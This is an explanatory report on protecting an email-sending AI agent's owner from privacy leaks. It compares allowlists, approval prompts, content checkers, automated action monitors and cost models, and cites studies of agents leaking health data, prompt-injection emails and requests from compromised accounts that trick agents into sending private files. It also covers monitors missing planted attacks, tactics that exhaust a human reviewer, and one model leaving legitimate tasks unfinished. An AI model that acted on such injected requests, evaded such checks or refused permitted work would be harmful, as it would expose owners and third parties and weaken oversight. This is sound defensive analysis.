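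Sentinel's result depends on complete records, which the researchers supplied. In a further test, it caught every violation with full records but an average of 51.6% after the researchers randomly removed half the entries. The 95.3% violation rate also reflects the study's design, since the researchers hid the deciding facts and discouraged questions. The rate shows what happens when a fact is missing, but not how often facts are missing at work.

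Newer models do much better when they can look up the facts. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) paired suspicious tasks with legitimate ones that differed in who had permission. Across 12 models, agents avoided the forbidden action in 88.0% of suspicious runs. GPT 6 Astra avoided it in 99.1%, but left 15.8% of the legitimate tasks unfinished.

In a follow-up with six models, agents took the restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed that they lacked permission, and in 10.3% when the deciding record was missing. Four privacy tasks accounted for 61 of the 100 failures with missing records. One required each person's consent, and the others required complete running totals. A personal mailbox often has no record of consent. For example, Ana's sister may have told her something in confidence over the phone, leaving no record for the agent to find.

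#### The case against confirmation alone

Wu and Gong argue that asking the user to confirm each external message is not enough. It interrupts legitimate work and encourages people to approve without thinking. It also doesn't supply the missing fact, so the user who shared the onboarding folder would see three harmless file names and approve.

They did not test a confirmation step, but the approval studies support their point about volume, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated. Their point about missing facts applies less to a personal mailbox, because Ana knows many of those facts. She would recognise her sister's secret in a draft, but she could easily forget that the folder contains a passport scan. A confirmation request that showed each file's contents would help more than one that showed only file names.

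Under Ana's current policy she wouldn't get a request at all for a message to the landlord, so another check has to stop it.

### How a permitted address can pass mail on

The gate checks the recipient's address but can't control what happens to a message after delivery. Several ordinary arrangements let other people read it.

| Arrangement | Who may read the message | What Ana can do |
|---|---|---|
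| Mailing list | Every member, including people who join later | List members individually, or hold all mail to the list |
| Automatic forwarding | The holder of another mailbox, which the gate can't see | Ask the recipient, and watch for replies from an unexpected address |
| Shared inbox | All staff who have access | Use a named person's address or a secure portal for private matters |
| Compromised account | The thief as well as the real owner | Remove the entry and contact the person by phone |

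The dentist's front desk probably uses a shared inbox. It is fine for receptionists to read a message about an appointment, but Ana may want only the dentist to see her blood test. Who should read a message therefore depends on its content, even when the address is on the allowlist.

Group conversations cause a similar problem. In a pilot test by Staab and colleagues, an agent revealed health needs, a separation and a planned marriage proposal when it sent a family reunion itinerary to a group and a vendor. Each person in the group might be entitled to know one of these facts but not the others. The agent should write for the reader entitled to the least information, or send separate messages.

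Someone who takes over a permitted recipient's account can ask the agent for more information, and the allowlist will permit the replies. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (Cai, Huang and Hou, 2026) tested 149 email tasks with normally worded requests, then with requests that pressed for exact figures, raw records or supporting evidence. Even with a model checking every draft, the share of tasks with a leak rose from 11.41% to 28.19%.

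An agent may put private information in a message because an email gave a plausible reason for needing it. In a case from *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), an email claimed that an outside benefits processor needed a patient's visit summary before it could pay a reimbursement. The owner had asked only for routine inbox handling, but the agent drafted a message containing private health information in two of three runs. Three runs are too few to establish a rate. A thief using the dentist's account could make a similar request.

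Messages to Ana's own address can also leak data. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how letting Microsoft's agent email the user's own inbox without approval allowed data to leak. The gate should therefore apply its content checks to messages to Ana as well.

### Checks on the content and what they miss

#### Content rules and checking models

A content rule searches a message for patterns such as card numbers or words like "salary". It is quick and rarely blocks a harmless message. However, it catches only what is visible in the text, which is why Wu and Gong's filter missed about 60% of violations. It is also best at finding the kinds of information that agents already protect best. Pattern matching can't determine whether a particular recipient should have the information, such as whether the landlord should know about Ana's holiday.

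A model can judge the meaning of a message. Wang and colleagues built PrivacyChecker, which has a model list each flow of information by the five parameters and decide whether it is proper. This cut leaks in the Gmail and Notion tasks from 26.3% to between 5.3% and 8.7%, depending on where they placed the check. Of 36 remaining leaks they examined from DeepSeek-R1 using PrivacyChecker on the original scenarios, 18 occurred because the model wrongly judged the flow proper. In another 11, the model correctly judged the flow improper but included the information anyway. A gate could prevent the second kind of mistake by holding any message that failed the check.

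Cai and colleagues added a small local model that rewrites each draft before the check, replacing sensitive details with more general wording. With normal requests, leaks fell from 11.41% to 4.03%, and more of the emails were usable. With pressing requests, leaks fell only from 28.19% to 18.79%. Models from the same family checked the drafts and scored the leaks, so the scoring may have missed some of the same leaks as the check.

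A checking model also needs to know the purpose of the message. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model remove sensitive content from finished drafts without knowing the task. Leaks fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages containing everything the recipient needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. They got a better result by having the agent name the recipient and the norms that apply to that person before writing. Among the tasks that agents attempted, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of complete messages rose to 86.3%.

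Telling agents only to preserve privacy did little to prevent leaks in tests by Staab and colleagues. The share of tasks without a leak changed by no more than 3.2 percentage points, and for one model it fell. The checker for Ana's gate should therefore receive her request and a short description of each contact, such as "landlord: repairs, rent and access to the flat".

Even then, it can miss what a recipient could work out. Staab and colleagues give the example of a message to a hospital's debt collectors that mentions "medical hardship", which seems vague but which the hospital can compare with its clinical records. Their system, PrivacyFlow, is designed to predict such inferences, and it cut the number of tasks that leaked information by 53% to 80%. It can also ask the user when it is unsure. It did so in 3.1% of tasks with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 89.4% with GPT-5.4. At the higher rate,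 an owner would have to answer a question in about nine tasks out of ten and would get little benefit from the agent.

#### Sensitivity labels

A sensitivity label marks a file or message as, for example, "medical" or "family only", so that the gate can check the label against the recipient. Unlike a content rule, a label works even when the text looks harmless, but only if the label exists and is correct. When Wu and Gong removed the labels that separate internal from external people and material, Sentinel caught 40% of violations, down from 100%.

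Few people label their personal mail. Ana's gate could label some of it automatically, for example by treating everything from her clinic as medical, but it would miss a diagnosis her sister mentioned in an email and anything Ana typed into the request herself. Labels can also be lost when the agent rewrites information. If it reads a blood test and writes "she has been unwell", the new sentence carries no label.

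The gate can handle rewriting by giving whatever the agent writes next the strictest label on anything it has read in the session. That would stop the sentence about Ana's health from reaching the landlord, but it would also block a harmless note about the leak if the agent had opened the clinic's email first. Starting a new session for each errand would reduce these false alarms.

#### Attachments, links and images

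A limit on attachments prevents the largest accidental disclosures. The gate could let the agent send text to the landlord without approval but hold any file until Ana approves it. This would stop the passport scan, but the agent could still copy the passport number into the email. When the gate asks Ana to approve a folder, it should show her each file separately, because Wu and Gong's oversharing cases involve one restricted file among several harmless ones.

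Links need similar treatment because a link that works for anyone who has it will also work for anyone who receives a forwarded copy of the email. The gate can require links that open only for a named account, but it can't prevent the account holder from downloading the linked file and passing it on.

Sending email as plain text closes the route used in the Superhuman attack, where private data left inside an image's web address, because plain text can't include remote images. It also can't hide a link's real destination behind other text. However, a plain-text email can still contain a web address with private data in it, which the recipient might click or a mail program might open to create a preview. The message itself can also disclose private information, such as Ana's blood test, to the landlord.

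#### Caps on volume

A volume cap limits how many messages the agent can send in a given period. Nylas suggests starting at 50 an hour and 200 a day for each mailbox. It puts Gmail's own limits at about 500 a day for personal accounts and 2,000 for Workspace, so a runaway agent would reach the cap before Google restricted the mailbox. Nylas's caps suit a business that answers customers automatically. If Ana's agent normally sends ten emails a day, a cap of 20 a day would reveal a fault much sooner.

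The gate should count recipients instead of messages, or one email to 40 people would count only once toward the cap. When the agent reaches the cap, the gate should stop sending until Ana has looked at the log.

A cap limits the damage from a loop, or from a thief who asks the agent for one document after another. It also reduces the risk of a chance failure. When Guo and colleagues ran each task five times, the share of tasks that leaked at least once was 4 to 19 percentage points higher than after a single run. But a cap can't prevent the first bad message, which could contain Ana's whole medical history.

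## How strict should the recipient policy be?

Holding every message for approval would have caught the email that sent Ana's blood test to her landlord, but it would also have held hundreds of harmless messages that month. An owner can choose among five policies: drafts only, approval of every send, a short allowlist with approval for everyone else, a broad allowlist with approval for everyone else, and automatic sending with a model that checks each message for risk.

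### The best case for each policy

Under a drafts-only policy, the agent writes emails and Ana sends them from her own mail program. If the agent's token doesn't permit sending, as Outlook's Mail.ReadWrite doesn't, a bug in the gate or a forgotten setting can't cause an email to be sent. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends this policy for OpenAI's always-on agents, because an agent may recognise that someone is waiting for a reply without understanding the relationship. Its suggested rule forbids the agent to send, reply or forward until the owner has approved the exact wording and recipients, and each message needs its own approval. Because a rule given in words is only an instruction, Ana should also withhold the sending permission.

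If Ana must approve every email, the agent can finish the errand once she agrees. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists sending email, deleting files and making purchases as irreversible actions that always warrant approval. This policy needs no allowlist that could go out of date, and it also guards against sending the wrong information to a permitted recipient, which no allowlist does. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* describes a case where it worked well. A tester's agent noticed an unbilled article, prepared the invoice and sent it after the tester approved.

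A short allowlist lets Ana focus on recipients she hasn't already judged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends more scrutiny for actions an agent hasn't taken before, and a first email to a stranger is such an action. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) says a policy tied to specific tools should determine what counts as high impact, rather than the model inferring it from the wording of a request. A list of addresses meets that standard because it produces the same result for an address every time and Ana can test it.

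A broad list might include everyone Ana has ever written to. The gate then holds little except messages to new recipients, which is where an attacker's address or an invented one would normally appear. This policy suits people who write to many acquaintances about unimportant things. Even a broad list is too narrow for some agents. Nylas gives the example of a sales tool that emails any prospect, and suggests replacing its domain list with a volume cap, human approval and a check for unusual recipients.

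Automatic sending with a model check has the best experimental support, at least for code, where Anthropic's check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent, instead of the user, decides whether to approve an action that would cross the sandbox boundary. For email, a model could check every message, including those to Ana's sister, equally thoroughly at any hour.

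### What current products do

| Product and setting | What happens when the agent tries to send an email |
|---|---|
| Claude's Gmail connector, outside Auto mode | Claude asks by default before every send, reply and forward |
| The same connector in Auto mode | Claude can send without asking, unless an automated check flags the action or the organisation requires approval |
| ChatGPT, "Always ask" or "Allow read actions" | ChatGPT asks |
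| ChatGPT, "Allow low-risk actions" | ChatGPT may ask or refuse, because sending email can count as higher-risk |
| ChatGPT, "Allow all actions" | ChatGPT can send without asking |
| Gemini, even with "Always allow" | Gemini asks if its Action Safety Agent finds that the action has real-world impact |
| Mistral's Work | Work asks |

The two Claude rows come from Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, which warns that Auto mode's check "can miss risky actions." On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that Auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Owners who are used to Claude always asking before it sends should therefore check which mode a session uses. Choosing Manual mode, or setting the send tool to "Always ask" where that option exists, restores the approval step. According to Engadget's *How to let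 Claude send emails for you*, the connector's tool settings start at "Always allow" for reading and "Needs approval" for writing.

In the Cowork side panel of Claude for Chrome, a separate setting defaults to "Automatically approve", so an agent signed in to webmail there could follow a looser policy than one using the connector. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) classes Claude's ability to send without confirmation as a hazard rather than an incident, because the OECD's monitor found no sign that anyone had been harmed.

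ChatGPT's standard account-wide menu doesn't offer "Allow all actions", but OpenAI may offer it for a single app or connected account. The choice can apply more widely than an owner expects. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* reports that ChatGPT, Codex and dots share the same plugin permissions, so a setting Ana loosened for a chat would also apply to an agent that works while she sleeps. Dots cannot send messages during unprompted research, which is read-only.

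OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules and a separate check before a dot acts. An owner can use Custom Rules to set which actions need approval, so they are the closest of these settings to a recipient list. Ana would still need to test whether a rule about her sister also covers Cc, Bcc and calendar invitations.

Google's Action Safety Agent sits between Gemini's planner and outside tools. Before an action that changes something, it compares the exact details of the action with the user's request and the steps so far. It also blocks spam and bulk messaging at the start of a task. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes the simplest rule of the group, under which the agent stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything.

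### How often automated checks are wrong

Google has published no error rates for the Action Safety Agent, but Anthropic has published them for Claude Code's two-stage check. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reasons about the same material before making a final decision.

The closest published test on email is in *SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026). The researchers trained a small model to choose between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. The training data came from eight workplace services and some public tests, and the researchers kept a ninth service, the mail server Mailu, for a final test. Two language models labelled the correct answers, and the researchers checked the whole test set.

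| Check and test | Bad or doubtful actions it let through | Harmless actions it stopped or questioned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fast filter, Claude Code | 6.6% of real oversteps, 1.8% of synthetic leaks | 8.5% |
| Anthropic's full check, Claude Code | 17% of real oversteps, 5.7% of synthetic leaks | 0.4% |
| Safety Sentry, email | 7.7% of actions that needed a question | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in the same role, email | 20.5% | 11.5% |
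| GPT-5.5 in the same role, email | 7.7% | 30.9% |

The second stage cuts needless blocks by a factor of about 20 but lets more bad actions through. At ten emails a day, or 300 a month, a 0.4% rate would stop about one harmless message a month, while Safety Sentry's 16.5% would add about 50 needless questions. This comparison is rough because the Mailu test includes server tasks such as relay changes, and Chen and colleagues filled their tests with doubtful and harmful actions that are rare in ordinary mail.

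Anthropic's check also can't determine whether the agent found an identifier, such as an email address, or made it up, because it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the material the agent has read. In Ana's case, it couldn't determine whether the plumber's address came from her landlord's email. Withholding the material the agent reads does prevent a hostile email from influencing the check directly.

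Two companies have also tested the check against attacks. Apollo Research, a safety company, planted synthetic attacks in recorded coding sessions, and the check missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards. Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in Auto mode, and none succeeded. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without any check, so that result is mostly due to the models' own resistance. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automatic reviewer and 19.03% without it.

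Data from real use also support the check. Among coding sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

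### The cost of allowing, asking and blocking

A cost model shows when each decision makes sense. Let $q$ be the chance that a message is bad and $L$ the harm if it goes out. Asking Ana costs $c$, she catches a bad message with probability $d$, and blocking a good message costs $b$. The expected costs are:

- Allow: $qL$
- Ask: $c + q(1-d)L$
- Block: $(1-q)b$

The idea goes back to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper from Microsoft Research. It describes LookOut, a program that read each email a user opened in Outlook and estimated the probability $p$ that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. Horvitz gave each combination of action and goal a utility $u$, with $A$ for acting and $G$ for a user who has the goal. Acting beats doing nothing when

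$$p\,u(A,G) + (1-p)\,u(A,\neg G) > p\,u(\neg A,G) + (1-p)\,u(\neg A,\neg G)$$

For Ana's gate, $G$ means that she would want the message sent, so $p = 1-q$. Sending a bad message has utility $-L$, blocking a good one has utility $-b$, and the other two outcomes have utility zero. The inequality then becomes $qL < (1-q)b$, which holds when allowing the message has higher expected utility than blocking it.

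An agent that can act, ask the user or do nothing needs two probability thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and one between asking and acting. LookOut let users set both. Safety Sentry has one adjustable threshold, between acting and asking, and its best value was 0.78 for a password service and 0.38 for a ticketing service.

#### A worked example

Suppose we measure $c$, $b$ and $L$ in minutes of Ana's time. A request takes half a minute ($c=0.5$), writing a blocked email herself takes five minutes ($b=5$), and a bad message takes a little over eight hours to fix ($L=500$). She catches 60% of bad messages ($d=0.6$). These values are illustrative.

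| Chance that the message is bad | Allow | Ask | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) | **0.25** | 0.60 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 (1 in 100) | 5.00 | **2.50** | 4.95 |
| 0.2 (1 in 5) | 100.00 | 40.50 | **4.00** |

Allowing a message and asking Ana about it have the same expected loss when $q = c/(dL)$, which is 1 in 600. Asking and blocking have the same expected loss when $q = (b-c)/((1-d)L+b)$, or about 1 in 46. The policy should therefore ask Ana about messages whose risk is between 1 in 600 and about 1 in 46, allow safer ones, and block riskier ones.

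The range shrinks as she becomes less attentive. If she catches 20% of bad messages, asking her is the best option only when the chance that a message is bad is between 1 in 200 and 1 in 90. If the share she catches is below $d = c(1/b + 1/L)$, which is about 10% here, asking is never the best option, and the gate should either send the message or block it. Anthropic's testers fell below that level late in long sessions.

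The same arithmetic supports using a model to check messages. If the check misses a share $m$ of bad messages and blocks a share $f$ of good ones, the expected loss per message is $qmL + (1-q)fb$. With Anthropic's rates of 17% for misses and 0.4% for blocked good messages, that is 0.87 minutes at $q=0.01$, about a third of the expected loss from asking Ana. The loss would stay lower than with asking as long as the check missed less than about half of the bad messages. Nobody has shown that a check does that well on personal mail.

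#### What the cost of asking includes

A single value for $c$ combines the interruption, the time to answer and the delay. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model these separately for several agents that share one person's attention. In their model, an agent can withdraw a question if it finds the answer first, which saves the person the time to answer but not the interruption. They also show that an agent with other work can do better by asking early, because the person can answer while the agent carries on. For example, Ana's agent could ask which plumber she means before it selects the photos.

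Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, studied when an agent should pause for confirmation, with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. The agent paused at points chosen using a model of how long it takes to find an error, correct it and redo the work. Compared with one confirmation at the end, these pauses cut completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them.

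The formula for asking also leaves out good messages that Ana refuses by mistake. If she refused 6%, as Yan's participants did, each request would take about 0.3 minutes more on average, and the risk would have to be above about 1 in 375 for asking to be better than allowing.

### When more requests weaken review

So far $d$ has been the same however many requests Ana receives. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a reviewer who gets tired. After $\ell$ reviews, the reviewer's reliability is

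$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $C$ is the number of reviews the person can do without tiring. With $C=25$, the reviewer is perfect for 25 reviews, catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th and only a fifth from the 65th onwards.

The simulation used 125 coding actions, mostly chosen to be difficult. With $C=25$, the safest policy sent 64% of actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of them through. The result shows that a gate's rule has to be judged partly by its effect on the reviewer. It doesn't show which review rate is best for real people because, as Turan acknowledges, it follows from the assumed fatigue curve.

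An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one bad action among harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success under a policy that flagged 88% of routine actions. Under a policy that flagged 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster could try this on Ana by sending her agent dozens of dull enquiries from new addresses, so that she is asked to approve a reply to each enquiry. The gate could limit the damage by grouping replies to strangers and capping how many it shows her in a day.

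### A month of Ana's mail under three lists

Suppose Ana's agent sends 300 emails in a month. The mix below is an assumption, chosen so that about 1 in 200 messages to people outside her regular circle is bad.

| Recipients | Messages | Chance that each is bad | Expected bad messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 regular correspondents | 200 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| Others she has written to before | 70 | 0.003 | 0.21 |
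| New recipients | 30 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

If the allowlist is empty, she has to review all 300 messages. If it contains the 20 regulars, she reviews 100, and if it contains everyone she has written to, she reviews 30. Suppose she catches 60% of bad messages when she sees 30 requests a month, 50% when she sees 100, and 20% when she sees 300.

| List | Requests | Bad messages sent | Expected harm (minutes) | Time on requests (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
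|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 300 | 0.49 | 244 | 150 | 394 |
| 20 regulars | 100 | 0.36 | 178 | 50 | 228 |
| Everyone she has written to | 30 | 0.43 | 215 | 15 | 230 |

The empty list is the strictest but leads to the most harm, because it spreads Ana's attention over 200 requests about her regular correspondents. If she caught 60% regardless of how many requests she saw, the empty list would do the least harm, at 122 minutes compared with 152 and 215. Whether she should review every email or keep a list therefore depends on how quickly her attention fades, which she can measure.

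With no review, the expected harm would be 305 minutes. Requiring her approval for every email would reduce the harm to 244 minutes but take 150 minutes of her time, so she would be worse off than with no review. The short list would leave her more than an hour better off than no review.

The short and broad lists take almost the same total time, and small changes in the assumptions can change which takes less. If a bad message took 1,000 minutes to put right, the short list would take 405 minutes and the broad list 445. If each request took a full minute, the broad list would take 245 minutes and the short list 278. The short list therefore tends to suit owners with confidential mail, while the broad list tends to suit busy owners whose mail is less sensitive.

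### Rare, severe losses

The average harm of 500 minutes could come from very different risks. Suppose 99% of bad messages each cause 100 minutes of harm, for an apology and a correction, and 1% each cause 40,100 minutes, or about four months of working days, because a thief uses Ana's documents to borrow money in her name. The average is still 500 minutes, and four-fifths of it comes from the rare case.

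Under the short list, the agent would send about four bad messages a year, and a severe one about every 23 years. She would see no severe loss in 96% of years, and after several such years she might widen the list, though that record would be too short to justify doing so.

A better approach is to treat messages that could do severe harm separately. Suppose the agent is about to send a bank statement to a regular correspondent, the chance of a mistake is 1 in 2,000, and a mistake would do harm equivalent to 40,000 lost minutes. The average loss is 20 minutes if the gate allows the message, 8.5 if it asks Ana first and 5 if it blocks the message. Blocking loses the least time, so Ana would do best to send bank statements herself, even to people on her list. A gate can apply this rule to attachments and account numbers it recognises, but not to a secret described in ordinary words.

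Some limits shouldn't be weighed against an action's benefit. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) subtracts separate penalties for interruption, questions, mistaken actions and loss of privacy from that benefit. But unless someone has established that the agent is authorised, it rules out any external action, however large the benefit, though the agent may still ask for permission. This rule suits harm to other people, which isn't counted when the penalties cover only harm to Ana. If the agent reveals her sister's illness, the sister bears most of the harm and never agreed to the risk.

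The choice of $L$ also affects the result more than any refinement of the formula. Turan counted a missed catastrophic action as 50 times worse than a false alarm. With that weighting, the best policy was to send almost everything to the reviewer, as long as the reviewer made no mistakes. Ana should test a few values of $L$ and see whether her decision changes before she tries to estimate $q$ precisely.

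### Choosing and adjusting a policy from data

#### A dry run that sends nothing

In a dry run, the agent does its usual work and the gate records each message without sending it. LookOut had an early version of this in 1999. In manual mode, it could show a red check mark whenever it would have acted. Before choosing a list, Ana can replay the recorded messages against several and count how often each would have interrupted her to approve a message. She should send the useful drafts herself, because otherwise nobody replies and the test never covers a second or third message in a conversation.

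Nylas considers an agent unready if it would have emailed the wrong person even once in its 14-day trial. This rule catches bad agents, but the trial is too short to show that an agent is reliable. At ten messages a day, it covers 140 messages. An agent that gets 1 in 100 wrong has a 24% chance of passing, and one that gets 1 in 500 wrong has a 76% chance. Allowing messages is better than asking for approval only if the error rate is below 1 in 600. To show that with 95% confidence, Ana would need about 1,800 messages without an error, or six months of mail.

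A dry run is also a safe time to test the agent against hostile mail. Ana can send an email from a second address that tells the agent to forward a document, then check whether the agent tries to and whether the gate would have held the outgoing message.

#### Planted messages that test the reviewer

To measure Ana's catch rate, the gate can show her a fake request about once a week with a clear fault, such as her landlord's name next to a lookalike address. The gate never sends this message, whichever button she presses, and afterwards it shows her whether she caught the fault.

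Twenty tests take about five months and give only a rough estimate. If she catches 12, her true catch rate could be from about 36% to 81%. That is enough to tell a careful reviewer from one who catches fewer than 10%, the level below which asking for approval isn't worthwhile. The estimate will probably be too high, because regular tests remind her that bad messages exist. Those reminders are useful in themselves, so she has good reason to continue the tests.

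#### Logs of holds and rejections

A falling rejection rate could mean that the agent has improved or that Ana has stopped reading. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found the same ambiguity in records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell. The researchers think habituation is the more likely cause, but they can't rule out better code because they had no direct measure of its quality.

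*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also proposes tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time. Planted messages help Ana interpret the trend. If she rejects fewer real messages but still catches the planted ones, the agent has probably improved. If she also catches fewer planted ones, she is probably paying less attention.

The log should separate approvals with an edit from approvals without one, because an edit often means she found a mistake. It should also record how long each request was open on her screen. The time until she answers is misleading. The code reviewers' response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as they gained experience, probably because requests waited in a queue.

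The messages held for Ana's approval don't show her what the agent sends to people on the list. She could read ten randomly chosen sent messages each week, which would take a few minutes and might show that the agent has been telling her landlord too much. Without that sample, a broad list looks better in the log than it is, because fewer of the agent's mistakes are held for her to review.

#### Widening and narrowing the list

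The gate can suggest adding an address to the allowlist once Ana has written to it herself and has approved, say, ten of the agent's messages to it over two months without editing any. Ten such messages show that the agent regularly has a reason to write to this person, and Ana can decide whether to add the address from what she knows about them. Ten messages are too few to show that the risk of an error is below 1 in 600. That would take 1,800 messages without an error, or more than two years even if all 70 monthly messages to occasional correspondents were counted together.

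One bad message is enough reason to narrow the list. If the agent sends something wrong to a listed address, the gate should hold all mail to that address until Ana knows the cause. If the cause was an attack or a fault that could affect other recipients, the gate should hold all outgoing mail. The list should narrow faster than it widens because a needless approval request takes half a minute and a bad message takes 500 minutes.

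The number of approval requests also needs a limit. If Ana starts catching a smaller share of the planted messages, the gate should show her fewer requests, starting by leaving out the safest group of messages. For example, it could add occasional correspondents to the allowlist for short messages without attachments. If she can't make any group safe enough to send without her approval, she should give the agent fewer errands or return to drafts only. Anthropic's coding check switches between automatic and manual control in a similar way, returning to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.
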